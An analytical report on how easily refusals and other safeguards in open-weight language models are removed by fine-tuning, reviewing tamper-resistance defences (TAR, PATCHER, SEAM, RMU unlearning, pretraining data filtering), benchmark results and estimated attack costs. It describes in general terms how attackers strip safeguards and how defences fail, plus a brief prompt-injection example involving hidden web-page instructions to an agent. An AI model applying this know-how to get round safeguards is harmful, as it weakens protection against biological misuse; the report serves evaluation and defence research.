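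The idea of a single pattern was probably too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) found several patterns that can each drive refusal independently. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 3% of a model's weights mattered for safety without also mattering for general usefulness. When Wei and colleagues froze those weights and fine-tuned only the rest, cheap fine-tuning still removed the refusals, so further training can apparently bypass a safeguard without changing the weights specific to it.

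These explanations are compatible, since a pattern that forms while the model processes the request could make its opening words more likely to be a refusal. But they come from studies of chat models from 2023 and 2024, and many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunities to decline. Any resulting improvement in the durability of refusals is hard to see in practice. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation, quotes a programmer who claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

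### What removal costs now

RAND's biosecurity tests of open-weight models had much the same result. Steph Guerra, whose team ran the tests, told RAND that removing the models' refusals was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Guerra concluded that many capable actors could obtain a strong open model and remove its refusals.

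Guerra's account omits the models' names, the cost of the tampering, and the refusal rates before and after it. "Low-cost" could mean ten dollars or several thousand, and it matters whether the stripped models kept all their ability in biology. The finding is credible mainly because it agrees with much other work. For instance, the Financial Times' reporters stripped a Llama model in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware.

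That Llama model dates from late 2024 and is much smaller than today's leading open models, from which refusals may be harder to remove. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that directly removing a model's capacity to refuse has uncertain results at frontier scale and often degrades the model. Lost ability would matter more to an attacker who wants help with a long and difficult project than to one who wants a single answer. Still, a very strong model may remain more useful than a weak one even after it is damaged.

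Defences have helped only a little. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, notes that methods applied after pretraining had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment of the weights). AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) still found that such protections often take little effort to undo, though it added that the effort varies and is not always clear. Guerra doubts whether developers will ever build safeguards that truly resist tampering.

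### What a removable refusal is still worth

Refusals in open models are nearly useless against a determined attacker with some technical skill, but they still have some use because most people who use an open model are not trying to get around them. Many people go further and conclude that the refusals are useless in general. Justin Cappos, the cybersecurity professor who compared an open model to a helper you take home, told CBS News that the safeguards are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them.

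The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Someone who asks a dangerous question out of curiosity or anger may give up when the model declines. A RAND (2026) report on defence against AI-enabled biological attacks says that cutting off information and materials may disrupt a lone individual with few resources, but that a well-funded group or a state programme is harder to disrupt and may respond more to the risk of getting caught. Guerra likewise thinks that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state.

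Refusals also matter where users cannot access the weights. Most customers of an inference provider cannot alter the copy it runs, so if that copy is unmodified, its refusals work alongside the provider's filters and bans. Publishing the weights can weaken even this protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that an attacker can study their own copy to look for flaws that similar closed models share.

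The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models running on computers that anyone could reach over the internet. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they found thousands of deployments and identified hundreds in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. This suggests that removal is common but far from universal. The true number of removals may be higher, since the researchers could read the operators' standing instructions to the model in only about a quarter of cases. The study also does not cover models on private machines, where someone planning a serious crime would be more likely to work.

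The same researchers warned that criminals could take over these exposed computers and use the models on them for spam or phishing. An intruder who can only send requests to such a machine has to use the model as its owner left it. Similarly, when an honest user's agent opens a web page containing hidden instructions to do harm, whoever wrote the page can't retrain the agent, so its refusal training may prevent the harm.

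Open models often fail to refuse dangerous biology requests even before anyone changes their weights. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse on biological safety grounds, found that even the best unmodified open model declined only 47.1% of high-risk prompts. Better refusal training could therefore do some good for current open models, even if it remained just as easy to remove.

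Refusals protect against people who don't try hard to get around them. They do less to stop the determined few who worry governments most, and a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model has to consider those few. The stakes of that decision also rise as models become more capable. In tests on two families of open models, removing refusals increased dangerous capability more in larger models than in smaller ones.

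### How much skill it still takes

The case for using refusals that can be removed depends heavily on the claim that most people can't remove them. That claim was stronger in 2023, when removing them meant assembling training data, renting suitable hardware and training the model without ruining it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that stripping safeguards once took a more informed and persistent person, and is now much easier for the average person.

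Many users don't have to alter a model themselves because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. In a pilot test of such copies, CTC at West Point found almost no safeguards left. Users still have to know that such copies exist, decide to look for one and find a machine that can run it, but these are weaker barriers. The hardware for the largest models costs more than many people can afford, but that limits access to the original as much as to the altered version.

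Coding agents may remove much of the remaining difficulty for people who want to alter a model themselves. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues that agents can help people remove safeguards from open biological models. It focuses on specialised scientific tools, whose developers usually rely on data filtering, so applying its argument to chatbot refusals is an inference. The inference seems sound because fine-tuning is routine software work, and undoing a refusal requires less of it than teaching a model a missing subject.

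An AI agent might decline to help fine-tune a model for a harmful purpose if its developer has trained it to recognise that purpose. But the code is much the same as for harmless fine-tuning, and the user need not explain the aim. The user could also turn to an open agent whose refusals someone has already removed. As agents improve, the cost of computing will probably limit attackers more than lack of expertise does, and the computing needed to remove refusal training already costs little.

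## Can a safeguard be trained to withstand fine-tuning?

Refusals are so easy to remove that some researchers have tried, before releasing a model, to train it to resist tampering. This has partly worked. Some of these models withstand hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, whereas ordinary safeguards often fail within a few dozen. But the defences have done much worse in independent tests than in their developers' own, and an attacker who keeps training usually overcomes them. The most resistant defences also tend to make the model worse at other tasks.

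### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known defence, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It is based on the idea that a developer can simulate tampering during training and adjust the weights until the safeguard survives it, whereas ordinary safety training improves only the behaviour of the model as released.

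In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[U(A(θ))] + λ₂ · K(θ)

Here A is a simulated attack and A(θ) are the weights it produces. U is a penalty that rises as the attacked model becomes less safe, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. K is a penalty that rises as the model loses ordinary ability. Without K, a developer could get a perfect result by filling the weights with random noise. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts, and were 4 and 1 in the biology experiments.

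Training starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous material for 64 steps and measures how unsafe the copy is. It then calculates which changes would make the attacked copy safer and applies them to the original, along with a correction that protects ordinary ability. It repeats this 750 times. Applying changes calculated for the copy to the original is a shortcut, because tracing how every original weight affected the outcome of 64 steps would take far too much computing.

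The choice of U matters a lot. An older method rewarded high error during the attack, but training met that target with a jump in error in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded uncertainty. Their training pushes the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens when it continues a hazardous text, which stalled the simulated attack throughout.

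The tests of TAR used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without containing any. Random guessing scores 25%. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly, and TAR cut this to 28.1%. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model's biology score averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best rival defence. TAR's average scores after attack were lower still in chemistry (27.1%) and cybersecurity (28.6%).

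The biology scores behind that average varied widely between attacks. Accuracy was 30% or below after 18 of the 26 attacks but above 50% after six, and the strongest attack raised it to 68%, almost the undefended model's score. Those six matter because an attacker needs only one method that works. When the team added one successful attack to those rehearsed in training, accuracy after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, so a developer can strengthen a safeguard against attacks it knows about.

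TAR also has drawbacks for honest users. It lowered accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions by 10.6 percentage points on average. Users could still fine-tune the biology model on economics, which raised its economics score by five points and barely changed its score on the hazardous questions. But if their training data includes material close to the blocked subject, the model may end up performing badly at everything.

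The method was much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, a TAR model fulfilled 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote in their preprint that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. In the conference version, published the following year, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds". They also shortened the standard test attack from 1,000 steps to 500. Some attacks in the preprint had run to 5,000 steps.

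The reason was a software fault that had made the tests too easy. A fine-tuning program shuffles its training examples, and a number called a seed determines the order. The team had meant to give the test attacks new orders, but a software library replaced their seeds with its own default. The test attacks therefore used only orders that had already been used in the model's rehearsals. Xiangyu Qi and other researchers found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied when they changed the order. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this, traced the fault and repeated their experiments. The resistance held consistently for 500 steps and became unreliable after that.

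They also corrected an unrelated mistake. The data they had used to preserve the model's ability was supposed to be harmless but contained a lot of hazardous material, which left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. This vulnerability disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the model.

The correction suggests that the original model had partly learned to resist the particular attacks rehearsed in training rather than fine-tuning in general. The wider field has a similar problem. In their review of open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues noted that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred.

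### Other ways to resist

Some defences disrupt the model's internal activity instead of training it against a long simulated attack. RepNoise trains the model until its activity on harmful answers resembles random noise, which should leave little information for an attacker's fine-tuning to use. Representation rerouting pushes activity on harmful requests away from its original pattern. Rerouting works well against jailbreaks, but in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, the rerouted model fulfilled 84.8% of harmful requests after tampering, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Fine-tuning can apparently restore the disrupted patterns quite easily.

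A different approach is to make harmful training slow to converge, so that it takes many more steps to reach a good result. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) does this by changing the curvature of the error, which is how sharply the error bends as the weights change. Suppose a weight lies at distance x from its best value, the curvature there is c and the step size is η. One training step moves the weight to a distance of

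(1 − ηc)x.

If ηc is greater than 2, the weight ends up further from the minimum than it started. High curvature in one direction therefore forces an attacker to take small steps in every direction, so weights in the flatter directions need far more steps.

A developer can raise the curvature without changing the model's answers. The developer adds layers that at first do nothing, then alters them and the neighbouring layers so that the changes cancel out. Multiplying by 600 and then by 0.01 gives the same result as multiplying by 6, but training behaves very differently in the two cases. In theory, a developer can slow training by any amount.

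The method in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* has two built-in limits. It slows training on every kind of data, so honest users adapting the model face the same obstacle as attackers. It also leaves the model's answers unchanged, so no knowledge is removed. If an attacker could rewrite the weights into an equivalent form with lower curvature, the slowdown would disappear. The mathematical guarantee therefore protects only against people who train the weights as released.

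Self-destructing models let harmful training go ahead but make it ruin the model's general ability. One method, SEAM, arranges the weights so that progress on harmful data and progress on ordinary tasks pull in opposite directions. Let H be the model's error on harmful examples and C its error on ordinary tasks. A small training step that reduces H changes C by about

−η ∇H · ∇C,

where ∇H and ∇C are the directions in which each error rises fastest. If those directions point against each other, the product is negative and C goes up, so the attacker gets a more harmful but less competent model. Another method, SDD, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else. An attacker who trains away these irrelevant answers is supposed to damage the model's ability to follow instructions as well. The drawback is that a self-destructing model cannot tell an attacker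 from a careless user whose data contains a few harmful examples.

### Longer rehearsals

TAR simulates 64 steps, and a real attacker may take thousands. Simulating a much longer attack before every adjustment would cost too much, so *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced a method called PATCHER that uses each simulated attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the original to reduce

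α · R(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · R(θ),

where R is the model's error on examples of safe answers and α is usually one half. The model thus learns to give safe answers both as it is and with the attacker's changes added. PATCHER then simulates a new attack on the improved model, and completes 15 rounds in all.

The main test used a small model with 1.5 billion weights and an attack of 2,000 fine-tuning steps. Afterwards, the PATCHER model fulfilled 18.2% of the harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. When the attacker used harmful examples from a different collection, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of the benefit disappeared. PATCHER also became less effective as the attacker's dataset grew. Its training took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training and slightly less time than TAR.

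In this comparison, the model defended with TAR fulfilled 91.2% of harmful requests, more than the model with no special defence. The comparison probably understates TAR's effectiveness, because PATCHER's inventors had an interest in TAR doing badly and ran it on a smaller model than the one it was designed for.

Longer simulated attacks helped up to about 300 steps and then brought diminishing returns. The paper's mathematics gives part of the reason. Let s be the number of steps the developer simulates and T the number the attacker takes, with s no larger than T. PATCHER follows an approximate direction of improvement, and the relative error in that direction is at most about

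η × [aT + b(T − s)],

where a and b depend on the shape of the error surfaces. Simulating as many steps as the attacker takes makes b(T − s) zero. But aT remains and grows with the length of the attack, so the guarantee gets weaker however long the rehearsal. This is an upper limit on the error, which means that a long attack need not succeed. The calculation also assumes that the developer rehearses with the attacker's own data, and the poor results on unfamiliar data show how much depends on that.

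### Scoring survival

A defence can look strong or weak depending on when testers measure it. If they test a model only before and after an attack, they can't distinguish a safeguard that failed at step 50 from one that failed at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore score the model repeatedly during the attack:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t).

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong after t steps of the attack, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score is safety multiplied by capability, so a model scores well only if it is safe and useful at the same time. The overall result, called the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of these scores from the start of the attack to the end.

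Take an invented model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.6 at release, which gives a score of 0.54. The score falls to 0.42 after 100 steps and 0.10 after 500. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of

100 × (0.54 + 0.42)/2 + 400 × (0.42 + 0.10)/2 = 48 + 104 = 152.

Dividing the area by the 500 steps gives an average score of about 0.30. If the model had stayed at 0.54 for 400 steps and then dropped steadily to 0.10, the area would be 248 and the average about 0.50, even though the first and last scores would be the same in both cases.

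Dahlgren and Muhamed scored 11 models over 500-step attacks. The published scores range from 0.145 to 0.358 and must be averages per step, since the raw areas under the curve would be far larger. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, scored best. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training, scored 0.321, while an undefended model from the slightly newer Llama 3.1 series scored 0.316. The 0.005 lead means little, because changing one routine setting of the attack shifted a model's score by 0.022.

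TAR came last, with 0.145. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Both figures imply that the model answered correctly less often than random guessing would, so it was probably failing to give usable answers. Random guessing would have scored about 0.19, which is higher than TAR's score and close to that of the weakest undefended Llama model. Low scores on this measure therefore can't be interpreted with confidence without a baseline for guessing.

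The product can also obscure what matters most to a government. A model with a safety score of 0.9 and a capability score of 0.3 gets 0.27, as does a model with 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for capability, but only the second would be much use to an attacker. The measure also penalises a self-destructing model for losing ability during an attack, which is what it was designed to do. Tamirisa and colleagues argue instead that keeping the model useful after tampering is the attacker's problem.

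### What TamperBench found

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest outside comparison, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless ones, and one alters its internal activity without changing its weights. An attack counted as successful only if the model remained useful, so for each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 variations and kept the one that produced the most harmful model without reducing its general-knowledge score by more than 10%. A grader then rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they complied.

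Each of the 21 models failed against at least one attack, which raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though by much less. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights, but a smaller set of tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results, and the largest model reached 0.93. Size alone gave no visible protection in that range, although today's leading open models are larger still.

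Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added a defence. TAR gave the most protection against the worst attack, lowering the maximum harmfulness by 0.12. But it also cut the model's general-knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, which works on the model's internal activity, preserved the general-knowledge score. It reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious fine-tuning stayed at 0.85.

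Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) named a method called Triplet as a leading defence in their February abstract. They dropped that claim from the abstract of the conference version, published in August, and concluded there that current defences largely fail.

To check whether the published models were simply poor examples, Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None of the 21 resulting models withstood the full set of attacks. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of the three models and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the general-knowledge scores of the Llama models to below 0.10, and attackers could still make those models harmful.

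The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used data in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. When the team tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, harmfulness on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same version failed against a full-strength attack. Some defences may therefore help against accidental damage even if they can't stop a deliberate attacker.

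### Why resistance wears off

An attacker's simplest option is to keep training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defences and concluded that each relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some protect the model only against small changes to its weights. TAR protects it against short simulated attacks. Defences such as RepNoise scramble the patterns of internal activity present at release, but later training can build new ones. Self-destructing models rely on a link between harmful and ordinary behaviour, and further training can weaken that link.

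SEAM's formula shows how this happens. The directions ∇H and ∇C oppose each other at the released weights because the developer trained the model that way. Each step of the attack changes the weights slightly, and both directions change with them. Far enough from the released weights, the directions may no longer conflict, and the attacker can then reduce the harmful error without losing ability. The attacker can choose how long to continue, since the developer can't change the defence after release.

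Zloczower and colleagues tested this prediction in 72 runs, covering six defences on four models at three strengths of attack. They ran each attack for 3,375 steps and measured the model's harmfulness and ability at 21 points. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise at about the same stage as in an undefended model, so the defences often didn't delay the attack for long. Under the strongest attack on a Llama 3.1 model, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

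Fine-tuning a safeguarded model to be harmful sometimes also made it less capable. One self-destructing model's harmfulness score rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its score on general tests fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That loss is probably too small to deter an attacker. In another case, a defended Llama 2 model became more harmful and also improved on the general tests.

One defence, VAA, withstood fine-tuning on one model, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069, but it had already cut the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425. On another model with the same defence, harmfulness peaked at 0.363.

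The 72 out of 72 result is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, since the smallest increase was only 0.022 and each run used a single seed. The researchers also left out TAR and RepNoise. Still, they used a basic attack and did not adapt it to any of the defences, so a skilled attacker could probably do better.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning can still fail under other kinds of tampering that require fewer resources.

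### Whether delay is worth the cost

Supporters of these defences can argue that even a temporary safeguard is useful. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around TAR, and present it as a way to raise attackers' initial costs alongside broader efforts to strengthen society's defences. The extra cost might deter some lone attackers, and a delay of some months might give software companies time to fix flaws that a new model could help people exploit.

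They also argue from tort law, which requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A company may fall short if anyone can easily modify its model for dangerous uses. A precaution can be reasonable without being unbeatable, so a defence that only made tampering harder might still count in a developer's favour.

Once one skilled team has paid the extra cost of removing a safeguard and published the altered copy, nobody else has to. The defence would therefore have to defeat the most capable person willing to share the result, for whom a few thousand steps of fine-tuning are a small expense. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest a natural upper limit on how expensive a defence needs to make an attack, since an attacker who had to spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost could train a new model instead. Attacks on present defences cost far less than that.

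Honest users, meanwhile, feel any loss of ability caused by the defence from the first day. A developer that gave up 10 points of general knowledge to protect a model for 500 steps would probably lose many of its users to a competitor without the defence. The case is stronger for defences that mainly prevent accidents and take little away from the model's abilities. CRL had no measurable effect against deliberate attackers in TamperBench, but it reduced the harm from well-meant fine-tuning with no visible loss of ability, which is reason enough for a developer to consider it.

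## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a language model?

Developers can keep much dangerous knowledge out of a language model if they filter its training data before pretraining. In the best-known experiment, filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, whereas unlearning, which is applied after pretraining, usually fails within a few hundred. But 10,000 steps cost only about $50 for a model of the size tested, and a filtered model can still use hazardous material that someone puts in its prompt.

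### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

The unlearning method that researchers test most often is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It works on the model's internal activity. RMU trains the model to produce a meaningless pattern of activity on hazardous text and to keep its original pattern on ordinary text. The developer adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

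E₁‖φ(t) − c·u‖² + α · E₂‖φ(t) − φ₀(t)‖²

Here φ(t) is the activity at one layer when the model reads token t, φ₀(t) is the activity before unlearning, and u is a fixed random direction. E₁ is an average over hazardous text and E₂ an average over ordinary text. The number c sets how far to push the activity, and α sets the weight given to preserving ordinary ability.

RMU scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous questions, so the model may score close to chance, but the knowledge can survive in its weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and fine-tuning restored that knowledge in 50 steps. A model trained without Wikipedia's biology articles needed 325 steps to reach the same level.

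Even when unlearning changes a model's behavior almost perfectly, the model can still relearn the removed knowledge quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an ideal case of unlearning. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

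All three models had behaved alike, so the difference must have been in their weights. The bilingual model apparently kept the machinery it had built while learning Korean, and fine-tuning only had to reconnect it. The same thing happened when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic. These models were tiny, but the experiment shows why testing a model's behaviour can't establish whether knowledge is gone. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

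### Filtering half a trillion tokens

*Deep Ignorance*, first published in August 2025, is the main test of filtering on models of a useful size. Its team came from AISI and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check each one carefully, so the team built a two-stage filter.

In the first stage, a program searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 papers on biothreat-related subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, estimates whether each remaining document is hazardous. It can clear a news story that merely mentions pathogens. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the classifier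 used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

The team then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. It trained one on unfiltered data and another on data without any of the documents flagged by the word list, which made up about 8% of the main collection. For a third, it used the classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. Since the models had the same design and amount of training, any difference in their knowledge came from the filter.

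The filters also removed a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier could catch 98% of hazardous documents only at a setting where 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. A developer can tolerate this when the flagged documents are a small share of the total, but the loss becomes serious if the hazardous subject overlaps with something customers want.

### What the filtered models knew

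The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. Models can sometimes guess an answer from the wording of the options, so the team also used a version in which the model has to complete a statement without seeing them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. When the options were visible, filtering suppressed the right answers less effectively than post-training defences did.

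Filtering had no visible effect on general knowledge outside biology, common sense or language skills. This is a clear advantage over TAR.

*Deep Ignorance* next tested hostile fine-tuning on biothreat-related papers and reports substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Those defences were circuit breaking, a form of the representation rerouting described earlier, and circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. The team left out TAR because other researchers had found it costly and fragile.

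Filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Most people who fine-tune an open model have no bad intentions, so this durability may prevent more accidents than resistance to attackers does.

These models were weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, where random guessing would get a quarter right. A leading model contains far more biological knowledge, some of which may come from documents that no filter for hazardous text would flag.

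Filtering also does little to reduce a model's tendency to behave harmfully. Experiments that filtered toxic text out of training data have found that the resulting models are sometimes easier to prompt into producing it than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but hardly any to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. A developer who filters for biology therefore still needs refusal training. Filtering suits cyber risks less well because the skills involved are mostly those of ordinary programming.

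### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* tested how well filtered models use facts that the user supplies, using 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did badly from memory but well when the abstract was in the prompt. An agent with a search tool could find such material by itself.

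When the team added circuit breaking to a filtered model, the model failed to answer even when the prompt contained the right passage, because circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal activity on the subject wherever the text comes from. Filtering in turn makes up for circuit breaking's weakness against fine-tuning. The team argues for combining the two because together they did better across the whole set of attacks than either did alone.

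The combination failed when the team fine-tuned the model and then also gave it the passages. This is the obvious attack for anyone with the weights to try, and removing the circuit breaking takes far less effort than teaching the model the missing biology. Combined defences are most useful on a hosted model, or against someone who downloads a copy and never changes it.

The test was easy for the models, however, because each answer was in the passage. A person planning a weapon would have to know which papers to look for, reconcile them and notice what they leave out. A model without background knowledge is less help with that, though how much less is unclear and may change as models improve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) warns that very capable models might pick up a dangerous skill from a few examples in a prompt, or from a few documents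 that slipped through the filter. It adds that such a model would have to reason at length about unfamiliar material, which would give a host's monitoring software more to detect.

### The price of 300 million tokens

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning would cost about $50 in computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using the hardware time that the *Deep Ignorance* team reported. They estimated that one full run would take about 10 hours on a single high-end chip, at $5 an hour.

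A rule of thumb gives the same answer. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so the run needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

At a realistic rate of 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a chip would finish in about 10 hours. The team's four fine-tuning runs took 34 chip-hours in total and cost about $170. An assessor who wants to allow for failed attempts might therefore use $200.

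Pretraining the same model took 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many, and would cost about $90,000 at the same rate. If pretraining cost is the most an attack could be made to cost, as TAR's inventors suggested, attacking the best available safeguard costs less than a thousandth of that maximum.

If a larger model needed the same number of steps, the cost would rise in proportion to its size. With C₀ as the cost for 6.9 billion weights, a model with N billion weights would cost

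C = C₀ × N / 6.9.

| Weights | Cost if C₀ is $50 | Cost if C₀ is $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | $50 | $200 |
| 70 billion | about $500 | about $2,000 |
| 700 billion | about $5,000 | about $20,000 |
| 1 trillion | about $7,000 | about $29,000 |

Nobody has tested the assumption of a fixed number of steps on large language models. If the number of tokens needed grew in proportion to the model's size, the cost would grow with the square of the size, and the lower estimate for 700 billion weights would be about $500,000 instead of $5,000. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that the number of tokens needed to undo a filter stayed roughly flat, at 100,000 to 130,000, as their models grew from about 0.1 billion to 1 billion weights, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more.

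The table also assumes that a model uses all its weights for every token. Many recent open models are mixtures of experts. Their layers are divided into many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token, so the computing would cost less than half as much as for the 6.9-billion-weight model. The attacker would still need enough memory for all 35 billion.

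It is uncertain, too, how much fine-tuning undoes a filter even at small sizes. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover what filtering removed, while *Deep Ignorance* presents it as the point up to which its models resisted. Full recovery could cost more. Other experiments point to much lower figures:

| Study | Weights | Text removed | Tokens to undo filtering | Tokens to undo RMU |
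|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Biothreat-related | Resisted up to about 300 million | Not tested |
| Shilov and colleagues | 0.25 billion | Biology | 85 to 92 million | 13 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.15 million, with filtering |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, and a model may reach that point by learning vocabulary and style before it can answer questions. But Shilov and colleagues used a similar measure and got a figure hundreds of times higher. The strength of the attack probably matters too, since Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training schedule that undid each safeguard fastest. A real attacker would do the same, so the $50 figure may be too high.

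### Who would be deterred

A price of $50 to $200 would not deter anyone seriously planning an attack. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that a person who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware and skill to run 10,000. A $20,000 computing bill might stop an individual, but would be unlikely to stop a group that can afford a laboratory. Only one person has to pay if that person then publishes the restored model.

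Good training text may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. WMDP's questions and the accompanying collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. On that basis, *Deep Ignorance* suggests that suitable data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Dangerous material would be harder to collect than the harmless substitute used in the tests.

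This obstacle mostly affects amateurs, who can't tell a sound paper from a useless one. Trained biologists and state programmes could assemble the collection, but they need the model less. AI agents that search and sort scientific papers will probably make assembling it easier for everyone. An attacker who has found the right papers can also put them in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them.

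### Finer filters

Several groups have since tried to make the removed knowledge harder to restore. Rathi, who works at Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that they could remove a hazardous paragraph and keep the rest of a useful article. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, because models small enough to train repeatedly are too weak for realistic tests. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the training program ignored the model's predictions of those tokens, and in another it also replaced the tokens with a blank.

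The benefit grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered version with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. The document-filtered version matched an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, compared with 1.5 times for the document filter.

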